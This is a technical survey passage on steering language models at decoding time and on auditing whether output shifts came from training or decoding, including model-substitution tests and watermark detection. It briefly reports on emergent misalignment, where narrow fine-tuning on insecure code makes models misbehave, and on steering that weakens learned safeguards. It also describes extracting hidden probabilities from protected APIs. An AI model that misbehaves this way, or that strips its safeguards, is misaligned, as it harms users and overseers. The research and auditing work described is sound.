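Most of the improvement came from the further checks rather than from reweighting to correct the mix. Reweighting alone raised SQL accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7% and made no significant difference to planning goals. Some of the further checks used information that users may not have. The planning check ran a known correct plan, and the data science check ran the code on the benchmark's own test case.

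Resampling saved computation. On three of the four tasks, the full method matched or beat a version without resampling that used ten times as many partial outputs. Loula and colleagues call the overhead minimal because the checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but that figure leaves out the extra computation of generating ten outputs instead of one.

Dang and colleagues tested lookahead on 500 SQL questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version blocks tokens that leave no way to finish within the length limit. The other also uses a small statistical model, trained on the language model's outputs, to estimate how likely a valid ending is.

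| Method | 1 partial output | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Blocking with length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Length limit and estimated chance | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Going from one partial output to eight helped much more than either kind of lookahead, so with eight, steering without the statistical model was almost as accurate on SQL as steering with it. In timings on a function-calling task, generation with ordinary blocking took 1.08 times as long as generation without steering, and adding the length limit raised this to 1.10 times. With the statistical model, it took between 3.1 and 10.2 times as long, depending on the model's size.

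### Block-wise search

Block-wise search draws several candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the one that scores best, and continues from there. With one-token blocks and a scorer that gives the exact chance of passing, eight draws in the A/B example include at least one B 83% of the time, and the search then picks B. Because it always keeps the best candidate, the search overcorrects, and A opens only 10% of the passing outputs instead of the correct 31%.

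The pass rate also depends on how the program divides its 16 tokens between the two positions. Drawing eight at each gives 93%, drawing twelve at the first and four at the second gives 95%, and drawing four at the first and twelve at the second gives 88%. The first choice matters more here because a good opening almost guarantees success.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* tests this idea on eight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its main method samples many candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one, within the same total budget as best-of-30. GPT-4.1 compared the results with unsteered replies to 300 prompts per dataset. The win rates below are averages over the eight models.

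| Task | Best-of-30 | Block-wise, more draws early |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 86.1% |
| Grade-school maths | 55.1% | 64.4% |

Block-wise search won 31 of the 32 comparisons, but finding higher rewards may not explain its lead. On maths with DeepSeek-7B, both methods reached an average reward of 0.31, yet their win rates were 42% and 29%. The maths figures are also win rates, so they don't show how many answers were correct.

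The best-of-30 column also shows how much a gain can shrink under a different judge. Beirami and colleagues prove that, on the score used for selection, best-of-n beats an ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 30 that limit is 97%, and the win rate for long replies should be close to it. GPT-4.1 preferred the selected reply only 55% to 81% of the time.

### When a token-level bias is good enough

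Blocking gives nearly the right mix when the chance of passing is similar after every plausible token. If the chance were 90% after A and 95% after B, A should open 79% of passing outputs, and blocking would leave it at 80%. Chances of 9% and 9.5% would give the same result, because only their ratio matters. A ban on a rare word will often meet this condition, but a requirement that a whole reply be kind may not, because the opening can largely decide whether the reply is kind.

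When allowed tokens differ in their chances of success, a token-level bias can still work if those chances can be predicted with little computation. Grammar tools already track which structures are open and which words are half-written. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model on this information and 1,000 unsteered outputs per grammar, then added the logarithm of each allowed token's estimated chance of success to its logit. Across 14 grammars for logical formulas, the average divergence from the correct distribution fell from 0.165 with blocking to 0.038. Average generation time also fell, from 2.97 to 2.52 seconds, perhaps because the outputs were shorter.

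A version that used only the candidate token, which made it equivalent to adding a fixed logit bias to the blocking, reached 0.129 and beat plain blocking on only half of the grammars. In one SQL question, several column names started the same way and differed only many tokens later. This version's divergence on that question was 1.986, compared with 0.082 for plain blocking.

No parser can supply this information for value criteria, so a learned model has to make the prediction, and the models Mudgal and colleagues trained were often wrong even about finished text. If a fair share of the language model's outputs already pass, drawing several and testing them whole avoids relying on such predictions. Rejection sampling needs five draws on average at a pass rate of 20%, but a thousand at 0.1%, where steering during generation becomes worthwhile even with an imperfect predictor.

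## What steering and training share, and where they differ

Instead of steering a model that rarely meets a criterion, a developer can train it until it meets the criterion unaided. Preference training usually has the same goal as reward-guided steering: a high average reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The best distribution for that goal, derived earlier, is q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

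r(y) = τ ln( q*(y) / p(y) ) + τ ln Z

So if training reaches this optimum, the log ratio of tuned to untuned probability equals the reward, apart from the scale τ and a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Anyone with both models can calculate this log ratio without a reward model.

In the "Sure" and "Well" example, with τ = 1, perfect training would lower the probability of a "Sure" reply from 60% to 49.3%. It would raise the excellent "Well" reply from 20% to 44.7% and lower the useless one from 20% to 6.0%. The log ratios of the new probabilities to the old are −0.20, 0.80 and −1.20. Adding ln Z = 1.20 to each gives the rewards of 1, 2 and 0.

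Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that this holds for any tuned model. If we define the reward as the log ratio, the tuned model is optimal for that reward by construction, so the identity is not evidence that training went well. For example, if training taught a model to flatter its users, the log ratio rewards flattery.

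The log ratio of a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Training therefore has the same effect as adding a context-dependent bias to every token's logit. A program can scale that bias or add it to a different model's logits.

### Scaling the effect of training

Preference training requires a choice of penalty weight, and comparing several weights normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid most of that work with a method called DeRa. They prove that, at the optimum, dividing the penalty weight by λ has the same effect as raising the ratio q*(y)/p(y) to the power λ. Applied to one token at a time, this becomes

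z̃ = z + λ(z⁺ − z)

where z and z⁺ are the logits before and after preference training. A λ of 0 gives the model before that training, 1 gives the tuned model, and anything above 1 exaggerates what training did. This is the DExperts formula with the untuned model as both main model and anti-expert.

The proof covers whole replies, so the token-by-token version is an approximation. In the example, halving the penalty weight (λ = 2) should raise the share of replies that begin with "Well" to 71%. DeRa would raise it only to 61%, because its bias on the first token doesn't account for the stronger steering of later tokens. After "Well", it would choose the excellent version 98% of the time, which is the correct rate.

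In one example from the paper, versions of Zephyr-7b were asked for help making a fake credit card. The model before preference training complied, the tuned model warned against it, and steering at λ = 10 still produced a refusal, but its words ran together. DeRa runs two full-size models, which doubles decoding time and memory. The researchers therefore suggest using it to find promising penalty weights and then training models only at those. They report that retrained models behaved very much like the steered ones. Mixing the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids the extra time and memory but performed worse.

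### Moving the effect to another model

Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning (EFT) uses the same formula as proxy-tuning, described earlier. It adds the log ratio from a pair of small models to a large base model's log probabilities. Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small tuned model favours places over dates but may pick the wrong city. A large base model may answer with the year, though it gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one. Adding the small pair's log ratio makes the year less likely, and the large model's probabilities then determine which city is chosen.

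The researchers used this to study what each stage of training contributes. They combined small and large models from three families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) on 256 prompts from each of two datasets, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On their scale, the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. The small tuned model is a more demanding baseline than the untuned large model used for proxy-tuning.

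A large base model with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy. The opposite combination, a small base model with a large model's tuning, mostly improved helpfulness. The researchers conclude that larger-scale pretraining adds knowledge and larger-scale tuning adds helpfulness. They measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 estimate the chance that a critical user would be satisfied, so a more polished style may account for some of the difference in helpfulness. In the Llama 1 family, the large tuned model was half the size of the large base model because no larger tuned model existed.

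For each token, EFT runs the large model once and each of the two small models once. With a 70B large model and two 7B small models, this takes about 20% more computation than running the large model alone. The small tuned model can also draft several tokens for the combined system to check at once, which made generation up to about 2.5 times as fast without changing the distribution of the outputs.

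### Maximising the log ratio

Even a perfectly trained model can assign a worse reply a higher probability than a better one. In the example, the "Sure" reply remains the most likely at 49.3%, although the excellent "Well" reply has twice the reward. The original model made "Sure" three times as likely as "Well", and the KL penalty preserves part of that difference.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD) tries to remove it by choosing the token with the highest log ratio, however likely that token was under the original model. The ratio compares a model trained on preferences with DPO to the same model before that training, when it had been trained only on example answers. AAD first discards any token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the top token's. Like DExperts, it needs this filter because ratios are unreliable for very rare tokens.

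AAD's rule amounts to DeRa with an unlimited λ and a filter, and small differences can have too much influence on its choice. Suppose the DPO model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 7%. If training raised the first probability by 1% of its earlier value and the second by 10%, AAD picks the second token.

AAD had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of four models and six preference datasets. The table shows how often AAD won, according to three kinds of judge, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork dataset. The EFT variant scales the log ratio by a fixed amount instead of maximising it.

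| AAD compared with | Reward model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding before DPO | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| Greedy decoding after DPO | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-2 after DPO | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| EFT variant | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

The most important comparison is with greedy decoding after DPO, which users would otherwise run. Human raters found a much smaller advantage over it than either automatic judge did. The 40 raters made 502 judgements in total. If these were split evenly over the four comparisons, the margin of error on the raters' 58.7% is about 9 points, so the advantage could be close to zero.

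AAD also gave mixed results on models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The paper's explanation is that PPO doesn't preserve the probability gap that AAD uses. The identity also applies to PPO if training reaches the optimum, but real training may not reach it.

Training can also build the effect of decoding-time steering into a model's weights. The researchers trained the model on new preference pairs, with AAD's outputs as the preferred replies and ordinary samples as the rejected ones. This nearly closed the gap between a model that started with 10% of the original preference data and one trained on all of it. Similarly, models can learn watermarks, which are statistical patterns added during generation, by training on watermarked text.

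### How many tokens training changes

If training acts as a bias on each token, one can ask how often that bias changes which token the model chooses. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used greedy decoding to generate tuned models' answers to 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the tuned model's next token.

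On average, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions, which the paper calls unshifted, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% the paper gives for its three pairs of 7B models. Most shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly at unshifted positions. The differences shrank over the course of an answer.

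Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the hypothesis that tuning is "superficial", meaning it teaches style, while the knowledge comes from the base model. They also found that a prompt they wrote with three example answers let the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B match or beat the tuned versions on the researchers' own benchmark.

The rank comparison has several weaknesses as evidence for that conclusion. The base model always continues text that the tuned model wrote, so the comparison doesn't measure what the base model would write alone. If each position independently had a 77.7% chance of agreement, the two models would write the same first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time. Many positions are also easy to predict, such as the second half of a word, and any two competent models would agree there. The paper needed a comparison between unrelated models to show how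 much agreement to expect anyway.

A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes. A token that rises from 40% to 99% may rank first both before and after training. If training cut the chance of an insult from 3% to 0.01% at every step, the tuned model's top choices might not change, and the analysis would record no shift. But over 100 steps, the chance of at least one insult would fall from 95% to 1%. For a value criterion that depends on rare failures, that drop matters more than the share of unshifted positions.

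Changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect, because one "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, reinforcement learning changed few of a 32B model's top token choices but made it much better at maths. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* reports that optimising only the opening of a solution, for example the first 32 tokens, and leaving the rest to the original model significantly improved accuracy on maths. At least part of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from starting with a better approach.

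### Letting a tuned model supply a few words

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) builds a method on the finding about shifted positions. It reports that base models tend to be uncertain at these positions. In one comparison, the base model's top token had a probability below 50% at 11% of positions, and these included over 80% of the shifted ones. Small and large tuned models often agree at shifted positions, though less often in some families. The large model's choice was among the small model's top three 65% to 83% of the time for Llama 2, but 38% to 47% for OLMo.

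In Nudging, a large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model writes about 10% of the tokens. Because the models exchange text rather than logits, they don't need the same vocabulary.

The table gives average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

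| Family | Large base | Small tuned | Nudging | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging clearly beats the small tuned model, which shows that the large base model contributes something. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the two Gemma models scored 6.7% and 4.7% alone and 86.0% together. Nudging's leads over the large tuned models are less convincing because each depends on one test. For Llama 2, that test is a coin-flipping task on which Nudging scored 57.4%, not far above guessing, while the large tuned model often answered that the chances were even and scored 38.3%. Without that task, the large tuned model leads by 58.6 to 57.9. The lead for OLMo also disappears without one arithmetic test. The researchers chose the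 best-performing threshold for each family, which slightly inflates Nudging's scores.

On a smaller sample of the same tests, Nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning. It was also 18.6 times as fast, but both methods ran through separate API calls without reusing earlier computation, which is a particularly slow way to run proxy-tuning. When Nudging reuses earlier computation, it takes about 15% longer than the base model alone.

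Fei and colleagues use "alignment" to mean following instructions, not conforming to human values. Their threshold, like the entropy gate, can miss harmful words to which the base model assigns a probability close to 1.

### One learned bias against LoRA training

All the methods so far in this section use a bias that changes with the context. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues tested how much of training's benefit they could get from a single fixed list of biases, one for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. They compared this list with LoRA, which used reinforcement learning to train about 10 million added weights.

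To learn the list, they sampled many answers from the unsteered model, scored them, and picked random positions in each. For each token i, they then calculated

Ẑ(i) = (1/M) Σ exp(r/τ) / p(i)

The sum runs over the positions where token i appeared, M is the number of positions sampled, r is the reward of the finished answer, and p(i) is the probability the model gave the token at that position. Dividing by p(i) corrects for some tokens appearing more often than others. The bias is ln(α + Ẑ(i)), shifted so that its average over the vocabulary is zero. The constant α keeps the bias finite for tokens that never appeared in a rewarded answer.

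For a test of correctness, exp(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a token has a 5% chance at each of 1,000 sampled positions and appears 20 times in correct answers, then Ẑ is 20/(0.05 × 1,000), or 0.4. This estimates the chance of a correct answer after inserting that token at a random point. A token with an estimate of 0.3 would get a bias about 0.29 lower, ignoring α.

#### Accuracy

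On 5,000 MATH problems, the list raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.3 points and don't overlap, so this gain is probably real. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.8%, with intervals of ±2.5 points.

The third benchmark, GPQA, had only 45 questions. The unsteered model answered 10 correctly (22.2%), compared with 13 (28.9%) for the learned list and 14 (31.1%) for LoRA. LoRA led the learned list by one question, and each interval extends 13.3 points either side. Cohen and colleagues judge LoRA to be stronger overall, but the GPQA results are too imprecise to establish that.

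The tokens that changed suggest where the MATH gain came from. Of the 5,739 tokens that appeared in the steered answers, the list made only 137 more likely. The most strongly promoted group contained the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", which also ended the answer because it marked the start of a new question. The tokens made less likely included "Question", "Examples", "Lesson", names such as "Alice", and remnants of web pages.

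This mostly helps the model finish an answer cleanly, which it seems to have needed. Its unsteered GSM8K score of 33.9% is well below the 55.3% that Hayase and colleagues measured for the base version of the same model. The two tests used different set-ups, but a tuned model scoring so far below its base version suggests that the prompt format made the tuned model miss many answers. A list learned under a better prompt might have raised the score less.

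#### Answer length

The aim of a second experiment was to shorten answers to MATH problems without reducing accuracy. The figures are average answer lengths in tokens, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Unsteered | Learned bias | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 ± 5 | 299 ± 6 | 5.5 ± 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 ± 7 | 864 ± 9 | 466 ± 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 ± 2 | 1,018 ± 2 | 276 ± 6 |

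LoRA shortened answers far more, but the two methods had different rewards. LoRA's reward was 1,024 divided by the answer's length if the answer was correct, and zero if it was wrong. The bias's reward was the logarithm of the same ratio, whether or not the answer was correct, and the researchers considered accuracy only when they chose the final settings. The table therefore reflects both the method and the reward. Qwen's unsteered average is also close to the limit of 1,024 tokens, so most of its answers must have run until the program cut them off, and the fixed bias didn't change that.

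#### What a fixed bias can carry

A fixed bias can make a model stop, use a certain format, or prefer one style of wording, because the same tokens help with those things in most contexts. It can't determine which theorem applies or which number is right, because that depends on the problem. In the length experiment, the list made "Check" less likely whether or not the answer was already correct, so it saved tokens but also discouraged checks that would have caught an error. For value criteria, a fixed bias could make insults rarer or a tone warmer, but it couldn't make a model refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, since that depends on the request.

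The limit doesn't come from having too few numbers to adjust. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector for each layer, leaving the original weights unchanged, and matched the accuracy of fully trained models on maths. For an 8B model, the vectors added about 130,000 parameters (0.0016%), almost exactly as many as there are numbers in Cohen and colleagues' list. The learning methods also differed, but the vectors had an important advantage because, as explained above, the effect of a vector added at an earlier layer can vary with the context.

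### Practical differences

| | Steering during generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Only while the software applies it | As long as anyone uses the new weights |
| How to undo it | Set the strength to zero | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |
| Access needed | Logits, hidden states or an interface that applies a bias | Weights, or a provider's training service |
| Extra cost per token | From almost nothing to several model runs | Usually none |

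A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on steering, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. A company that runs its own model can rely on steering and choose a different strength for each user or task. Steering can also weaken safeguards that a model learned in training.

Zhang and colleagues list three situations that favour steering over training: the model is too large to train, its owner gives access only to logits, or the data is private. When the data is private, a small model on the user's device can learn from it and steer a large central model without exposing the data. But few commercial models now offer logit access. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, argue that such access would allow more powerful adaptation than prompting does.

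The label "training-free" can also mislead. Proxy-tuning, EFT and Nudging need a small model that is already tuned. DeRa and AAD need a tuned version of the model they steer, so they remove the need to train further versions but not the first. Cohen and colleagues' list requires no weight changes, but it needs thousands of scored answers and the probability of each sampled token.

Whether steering saves computation depends on how much text the model will write. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a steering method runs a second model of the same size and replaces simple fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. The second model would use more computation than the fine-tuning after about 30 million generated tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than simple fine-tuning because the model also has to generate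 its own training answers, so steering that replaced it would save computation for longer. A fixed logit bias adds almost no computation per token and might never use more than training would.

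## Finding out whether a shift came from decoding or from training

Training and steering can change the same probabilities, so a rise in the criterion rate isn't enough to tell which one caused it. Someone who controls the model can find out by switching each off in turn. An outsider has to work from token probabilities, if the provider returns them, or from text alone.

### Running all four combinations

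With both sets of weights and control over decoding, one can run the original and the trained model, each with the bias off and on. The prompts, system message, temperature, top-p and length limit should be the same in all four runs. Suppose the criterion rates come out like this:

| | Bias off | Bias on | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Trained weights | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
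| Effect of training | +20 points | +13 points | |

The bias adds 15 points to the original model but only 8 to the trained one. The difference, 8 − 15 = −7 points, is the interaction. Training adds 20 points without the bias and 13 with it, which gives the same difference. A negative interaction suggests that the effects of training and the bias partly overlap.

Together, the bias and training raise the rate by 28 points, but the number of points that come from decoding depends on the order in which we count them. The bias contributes 15 points if we count it first and 8 if we count it after training.

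Part of a negative interaction can arise because the trained model has less room to improve. Comparing odds is one way to check this. The bias multiplied the original model's odds of passing by 1.83, and the same factor would have taken the trained model from 60% to 73%. The trained model reached only 68% with the bias, so some overlap remains. With 1,000 independent outputs per run, the margin of sampling error on the interaction is about 6 points.

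The settings need to be kept equal, because a difference in prompt format (as in the proxy-tuning experiments) or in decoding settings (as in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments) would be counted here as an effect of training.

### Matched controls

The four runs show how much training changed the criterion rate, but not which part of the training caused the change. Fine-tuning on almost anything can change the format and length of a model's replies and how readily it refuses. A matched control is a second model trained the same way but without the part under study.

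In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built such controls into a benchmark for emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that induce this effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with the same settings and random seed, but with harmless replies. They compared every fine-tuned model with the original model and left out test prompts from the training domain.

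The controls became barely more misaligned, which suggests that the harmful replies were the cause, rather than the training prompts or fine-tuning in general. The test prompts alone don't explain the bad behaviour either, since the controls were given the same ones. But each model was trained only once on each dataset, so it's unclear how much the results would vary with the random seed.

In the example above, suppose a control model trained on the same prompts with neutral replies reached 45% without the bias. Then 5 of the 20 points would come from fine-tuning in general and 15 from the content of the replies. A bias also needs a control. An and colleagues' shuffled token scores served as one because they kept the size of the bias but removed its connection with reading level.

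### Looking for a constant shift

An auditor who can't change the model may still be able to read its token probabilities and compare them with those of a reference model, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. Both models have to process exactly the same contexts. For any two tokens i and j, the auditor calculates

ln( p′(i) / p′(j) ) − ln( p(i) / p(j) )

where p′ comes from the suspect model and p from the reference. If the only difference is a fixed logit bias, the result is bᵢ − bⱼ in every context. Choosing a token j that has no bias leaves bᵢ alone.

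If a token rises from 5% to 28% in one context and from 1% to 6.9% in another, its log-odds rise by 2 both times, which points to a fixed bias. Training that made a model ruder in arguments but not in recipes would produce different shifts in the two settings.

Plotting the suspect model's log-odds against the reference model's can distinguish a change of temperature from a fixed bias. Halving the temperature doubles every log-odds, so the line has a slope of 2. A fixed bias keeps the slope at 1 and moves the line up or down. If the points scatter around the line, the change depends on context. Scatter alone is not evidence of training, because a hidden prompt or steering with a pair of models, as in DExperts, could also cause it.

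Measurements can also vary when neither the model nor the decoding has changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that log-probabilities from the same model differed slightly between software packages and between types of GPU. An auditor therefore needs to know how much two unaltered copies of the same model differ before drawing conclusions from a small shift.

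#### Getting the probabilities

Few services return a probability for every token, but a service that accepts a logit bias can be enough. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, add a large known bias to a rare token so that it appears among the most likely ones, then undo the bias arithmetically. Suppose the top token has a probability of 40%. After the auditor adds 10 to the rare token's logit, the service reports 30% for the top token and 25% for the rare one. The rare token's original probability is then

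0.25 × e⁻¹⁰ × (0.40 / 0.30) ≈ 0.000015

Recovering one complete distribution takes about 25,000 calls if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each call returns five probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted the feature after researchers showed that this was possible.

#### A limit that more data can't remove

Suppose one developer trains a constant vector b into a model's output layer, so that the logits change from Wh + c to Wh + c + b. Another developer leaves the weights alone and has the decoding software add b to the logits. Both systems produce the same logits for every prompt, and therefore the same distribution of text. An auditor can't tell them apart from any number of outputs, and would have to inspect the weights or the decoding software.

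### What the output matrix can produce

Most biases can also be detected from the logits. The output matrix W computes all the logits from a hidden state of d numbers, so without a bias they lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues estimated d at about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A bias chosen without regard to W will almost certainly move the logits outside that space.

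A toy model with three tokens and a single hidden number h has logits 2h, h and −3h, so the first logit minus twice the second is always zero. Suppose the service adds 1 to the first token's logit. Services usually return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by an unknown constant, so the auditor subtracts their average to remove it. This gives 2h + 2/3, h − 1/3 and −3h − 1/3. The first minus twice the second is now 4/3 for every value of h.

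A real audit works the same way in more dimensions. The auditor collects slightly more than d full outputs from the reference, computes the space they span, and measures how far the suspect's outputs lie outside it. A fixed bias produces the same offset vector in every context. Finlayson and colleagues used saved checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small open model, to test how specific the space is. An output from one checkpoint lay in that checkpoint's space but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

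The table extends their guide to interpreting such changes so that it also covers the kinds of steering discussed so far. It assumes that the auditor can obtain full, untruncated distributions.

| What the auditor finds | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Same logits | No change |
| New logits, same space | Hidden prompt, steering vector, or training that left W unchanged |
| Same offset from the space in every context | Fixed logit bias, or the same bias trained into the output layer |
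| Space changed in only a few dimensions | LoRA training of W |
| New space with d dimensions | Full fine-tuning, or another model of the same width |
| Space with many more than d dimensions | Logits from other models added during generation |

The last two rows could distinguish proxy-tuning from the training it imitates. A directly tuned model still has a single output matrix with d columns, while proxy-tuning adds the logits of two smaller models, which can add as many dimensions as their output matrices have columns. The LoRA row is harder to use because Finlayson and colleagues did not give an efficient way to detect such a change and left that to future work.

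A fixed bias can also stay inside the space, if it equals Wv for some vector v. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a further constraint that could expose such a bias. In nearly all current models, the rescaling mentioned earlier puts the final hidden states on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Adding the bias is equivalent to adding the same v to every final hidden state after the rescaling. This moves the whole ellipse, so the outputs no longer fall on the original one. Adding a vector at an earlier layer leaves the outputs on the original ellipse.

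In a test with several open-weight models, each output was closest to its own model's ellipse by several orders of magnitude. A constant temperature resizes the ellipse but keeps every output at the same distance from it, so the check still works. If the service returns fewer than d probabilities, the check is much weaker.

### Comparing text alone

Many services return only text. An auditor can still sample replies from such a service and from a reference model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A good test rarely raises a false alarm and has high power, meaning a high chance of detecting a real difference.

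#### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Let s be the average count. The test statistic is

s(reference, reference) + s(service, service) − 2 · s(reference, service)

If two replies from the same set match at 6 positions on average, and two replies from different sets match at 5, the statistic is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. It should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To see how large it gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recalculate it each time.

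With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of change: quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save money, and a watermark that biases the logits. In a separate experiment, the test also usually detected fine-tuning, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (a provider's version of a particular model) from nine companies selling access to four Llama models in summer 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than a different language model would have.

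The test reacts to changes in both the weights and the decoding, so it can't show which one a provider changed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, make this point about their own audit of unofficial resellers. They treat a difference in behaviour as evidence of substitution only if the replies also match the fingerprint of a specific other model, and even a match doesn't prove substitution. Of the 24 endpoints they checked, 11 failed the fingerprint test.

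#### A test based on ranks

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt with the reference model and scores every reply, including the service's, by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be. The auditor then finds the percentile of the service's score among the reference scores. If the two models are the same, the percentiles across many prompts should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

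The prompts can be ordinary user requests, so a dishonest provider is less likely to spot an audit and answer it with the genuine model. But the test assumes that both models use the same decoding settings. If the service used a lower temperature without disclosing it, its replies would contain more high-probability tokens, and the replies' percentiles would cluster at one end even if the weights were correct.

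#### Fitting the temperature first

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. It looks for providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, and it treats a range of temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts as honest choices. For each reply, it runs the claimed model over the text and calculates

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √( Σₜ σₜ² )

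Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's distribution at that position. The method picks the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch come closest to summing to zero. It then counts the replies whose z-scores are still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

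The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers took to be honest. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Whether power was low depended on details of how the provider served the substitute. Power was 69% on long replies when the substitute was an older Qwen model from one provider, and zero when the same model came from its developer's own platform.

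The researchers also calibrated versions of the rank test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest settings, and both then had zero power against 10% substitution. A test that tolerates ordinary decoding differences therefore has to lose some sensitivity, but API-TAIL loses less when detecting substitution. It is less suited to detecting a mild bias in every reply, because fitting the temperature could absorb part of the shift.

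#### How far to trust these tests

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from Model Equality Testing. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20%. On larger ones, the test did no better than chance when 20% of the replies came from the quantized model. They also warn that different inference software can make an honest provider fail the test. When they compared several services with their own copies of two models under greedy decoding, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts.

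Some of the 11 endpoints that differed in 2024 may therefore have had the right weights but different software. Chance is unlikely to explain all 11 differences, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 identical endpoints.

### Finding a pattern one already knows

Detection is much easier when the auditor knows exactly what pattern to look for, as with the watermarks mentioned earlier, which let a provider recognise its own text. The best-known scheme uses a secret key and the previous token to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list, then adds a constant to the logits of the green tokens. The list changes at every step, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

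Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. If 25% of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50. Suppose a text contains 80:

z = (80 − 200 × 0.25) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / 6.12 = 4.9

Unwatermarked text would score this high about one time in two million, assuming the tokens are independent. If green tokens had 25% of the probability at every step, a bias of 0.69 would raise their share to 40%. Reaching that share in real text takes a larger bias because many steps have just one plausible token.

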